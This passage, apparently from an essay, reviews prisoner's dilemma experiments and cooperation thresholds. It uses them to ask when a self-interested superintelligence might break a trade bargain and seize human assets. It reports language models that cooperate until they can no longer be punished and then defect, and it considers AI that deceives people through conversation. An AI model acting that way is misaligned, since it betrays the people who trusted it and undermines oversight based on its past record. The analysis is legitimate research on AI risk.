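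About 65 percent of all choices matched the formula, and only two of the 100 students followed it throughout. Just over half cooperated at least once after they had defected, which can't raise a player's score against a program that always defects after the player's first defection. Others began by cooperating and then defected, perhaps because they thought the game was about to end. Duffy and colleagues call this "sniping". It was risky because the chance of another round never changed. But a player who knew when each game would end could have earned 4,680 points in total, compared with 4,050 for following the formula.

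Students who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to cooperate after defecting. They also responded more strongly to the highest δ, and their cooperation fell faster in later rounds. A superintelligence would be very different from these students, but an AI that calculated its payoffs correctly wouldn't cooperate below the threshold by mistake, as many of the students did.

### Doubt about the other player

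People who play each other can't be sure the other side is using grim trigger. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers on such games, with 2,415 players and more than 157,000 choices. They found that people need practice before δ makes much difference. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that in a player's first repeated game, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 adds about 13 percentage points to first-round cooperation. By the fifteenth game, the same change adds about 61 points.

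Players usually cooperate less with practice when δ is too low to support cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that cooperation emerges among experienced players only if it is a possible equilibrium.

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, propose a stricter threshold, which also counts the loss from being cheated. One way to derive it is to suppose that a player thinks the other side is equally likely to use grim trigger or to defect in every round. Against grim trigger, cooperating and defecting are worth the same as in the derivation of δ*. Against a permanent defector, cooperating yields S once and P from then on, while defecting yields P in every round. Cooperating is at least as good on average when

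R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the stricter threshold is 0.6, compared with a δ* of 0.5. The table shows how often players in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data cooperated in the first round when δ was above or below each threshold.

| Discount factor | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
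|---|---|---|---|
| Below δ* | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| At or above δ* | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Below the stricter threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| At or above the stricter threshold | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The gap around δ* is less precise than it looks because the data include few cases just below the threshold. Of the eight combinations of payoffs and δ that fall below δ*, six are one-shot games and the other two have a δ of 0.5. The data therefore mostly compare one-shot games with long repeated games.

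The stricter threshold explains some failures to cooperate that δ* can't. In one experiment the payoffs were equivalent to T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −8, which makes δ* 0.5 but the stricter threshold 0.9. With δ at 0.75, players cooperated very little. But exceeding the stricter threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation. With T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3.5, the stricter threshold is 0.8, yet when δ was 0.875 only about a third of players cooperated in the first round of their seventh game.

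In these experiments both players have the same payoffs, so each feels both the temptation to cheat and the fear of being cheated. In a bargain between humans and a superintelligence, the AI would have most of the temptation and the humans most of the fear. If being cheated leaves the AI no worse off than mutual defection, S equals P and the AI's stricter threshold equals δ*.

For humans the loss from being cheated could be enormous. Suppose they get 3 a year from trading and 1 a year without it, gain nothing by cheating, and would get −100 in the year the AI robbed them. Their stricter threshold is then 101/103, or about 0.98. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, they would have to be about 72 percent sure of the AI before it made sense to trade. (This counts only property that trading exposes. If the AI could take their land anyway, refusing to trade wouldn't protect it.)

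Human distrust could also provoke the breach that people fear, because an AI that expects them to stop trading has less to lose by robbing them.

### Algorithms and chatbots as partners

In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (2024), Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues tested both thresholds on a program designed only to maximize its own payoff. With T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0, δ* was 0.375 and the stricter threshold was about 0.583. They recruited 1,847 people online and told each one whether the opponent was a person, a program that imitated people or a program that maximized its own payoff. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round, excluding their first three games.

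| Opponent | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41% | 53% | 77% |
| Program imitating people | 26% | 30% | 65% |
| Program maximizing its payoff | 10% | 8% | 57% |

The payoff-maximizing program learned by trial and error against the imitator. It never cooperated in the first round when δ was 0.4 or 0.55, and always did when δ was 0.85. At 0.55 it was more than patient enough to cooperate with a reliable grim-trigger player, but the imitator behaved as erratically as people do. A self-interested AI may therefore need more patience than δ* if it doubts that humans will respond as grim trigger requires.

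Blonski and colleagues say the program's behavior matches the stricter threshold perfectly. But with only three values of δ, any threshold between 0.55 and 0.85 would fit equally well. They had planned to test another value above 0.583 but didn't.

At 0.85, people cooperated with the program less often than with other people, even though it always opened by cooperating. The program earned an average of 56 points, compared with 87 for the people who played against it.

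*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) found a similar reluctance towards GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. Between March and June 2026, 234 people played repeated games against the model or another person, with a δ of 0.8 and payoffs of T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. These payoffs give a δ* of (37 − 30)/(37 − 17), or 0.35, and a stricter threshold of 24/37, or about 0.65. Both are below 0.8, so both sides were patient enough to cooperate by either standard.

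Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98 percent of games, while people did so in 50 to 65 percent. Cooperation broke down in about 64 percent of the games, and the person defected first in nearly all of those. One conversation before each game raised the share of rounds in which people cooperated from 49 to 84 percent. Allowing chat before every round added less than one percentage point. In that condition, people cooperated about 8 points more with the model than with another person.

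This suggests that talking can reduce the doubt that keeps people from cooperating. But GPT-5.2 usually did what it said it would, so the experiment doesn't show how people would fare against an AI that used conversation to deceive them.

It also raises doubts about whether humans would carry out a threat to end trade. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when their partner defected, they carried out threats to punish it only about half the time. GPT-5.2 was much less forgiving. Without chat, it almost always punished a defection, and the punishment lasted 2.4 rounds on average.

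### Whether language models respond to the future

GPT-5.2 faced only one value of δ, so its cooperation at 0.8 doesn't show that it would have defected below 0.35. Evidence on older models suggests that it might not have. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Kasberger and colleagues (2023) in which pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates that barely changed with the chance of another round. They also cite Akata and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-4 didn't respond to that chance.

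Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments between language models and simple programs, including grim trigger. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and told the models to maximize their total score. The game had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Only 0.25 was below the δ* of 0.5.

OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, even where this served them badly, while Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and adapted better to changed conditions. The models often mentioned the chance of the game ending when they explained their moves, but this doesn't show that they applied the formula. In one game with a 25 percent chance of ending, a Gemini model gave that chance as a reason to go for points now. Cooperation would still have been the better choice against a grim-trigger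 player, although this opponent had already defected twice.

Experimenters can also remove the threat of future retaliation by changing partners, since a player who won't meet the same partner again can't lose that partner's cooperation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with fixed partners and 28.5 percent with shuffled ones. Most language models showed no comparable drop. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. With shuffled partners, Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent.

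Kang's simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, confirmed that planning one move at a time generally isn't enough to sustain cooperation, but comparing whole plans of future play can be.

High cooperation rates are hard to interpret when the models aren't given δ. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated in about 89 to 95 percent of choices through round 15, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Nobody had told them how long the game would last, so whether they met the threshold of 0.5 depends on what they assumed about its length.

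A known last round gives a clearer test of why a model cooperates, because defecting in that round can't lose it any later cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including in ten-round games whose length the models knew. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than 54 percent in each round through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth round. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round.

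Gemini 3 Pro's first nine rounds would have been a poor guide to how it acted once it could no longer be punished. Claude Opus 4.6 might value cooperation for its own sake, in which case the patience condition doesn't describe it. But Affonso can't rule out that Claude didn't reason backwards from the last round.

Cooperation also changed between generations of models. It fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. So humans couldn't infer much from one model's good record about how its successor would treat them.

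### Thresholds and breaches that nobody has tested

All these thresholds are far below the δ of at least 0.99 that an AI would need if it could seize assets worth a hundred years of trade. The highest δ* in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data is about 0.72. An experiment testing a threshold of 0.99 would need games that last 100 rounds on average and a payoff for cheating about a hundred times the gain from one round of cooperation.

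The most patient players in the data had a δ of 0.95, above both thresholds for their game. There were only 36 of them, and about 60 percent cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. The experimenters set δ by ending games at random, so these results don't show how players would weigh payoffs years away.

The players in these experiments also had equal power. A player who defected could gain a few points, but couldn't take everything the other had earned, make the other work or use the proceeds to become stronger. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to a seizure, with two language-model agents in a game that ends as soon as either attacks. The game stops after ten periods, but the agents know only that the number is unknown. The prompt ranks the outcomes but gives them no numerical payoffs, so the game has no δ* to compare with the agents' choices.

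Present models also have little at stake in these games. In the 2024 experiment by Blonski and colleagues, the money the programs earned stayed in the experimenters' budget. A language model plays for points because it is prompted to, and its training may have given it habits of cooperation unrelated to the payoffs. A superintelligence that wanted land or energy could weigh a breach very differently, even if it had cooperated as much as GPT-5.2 when playing for points.
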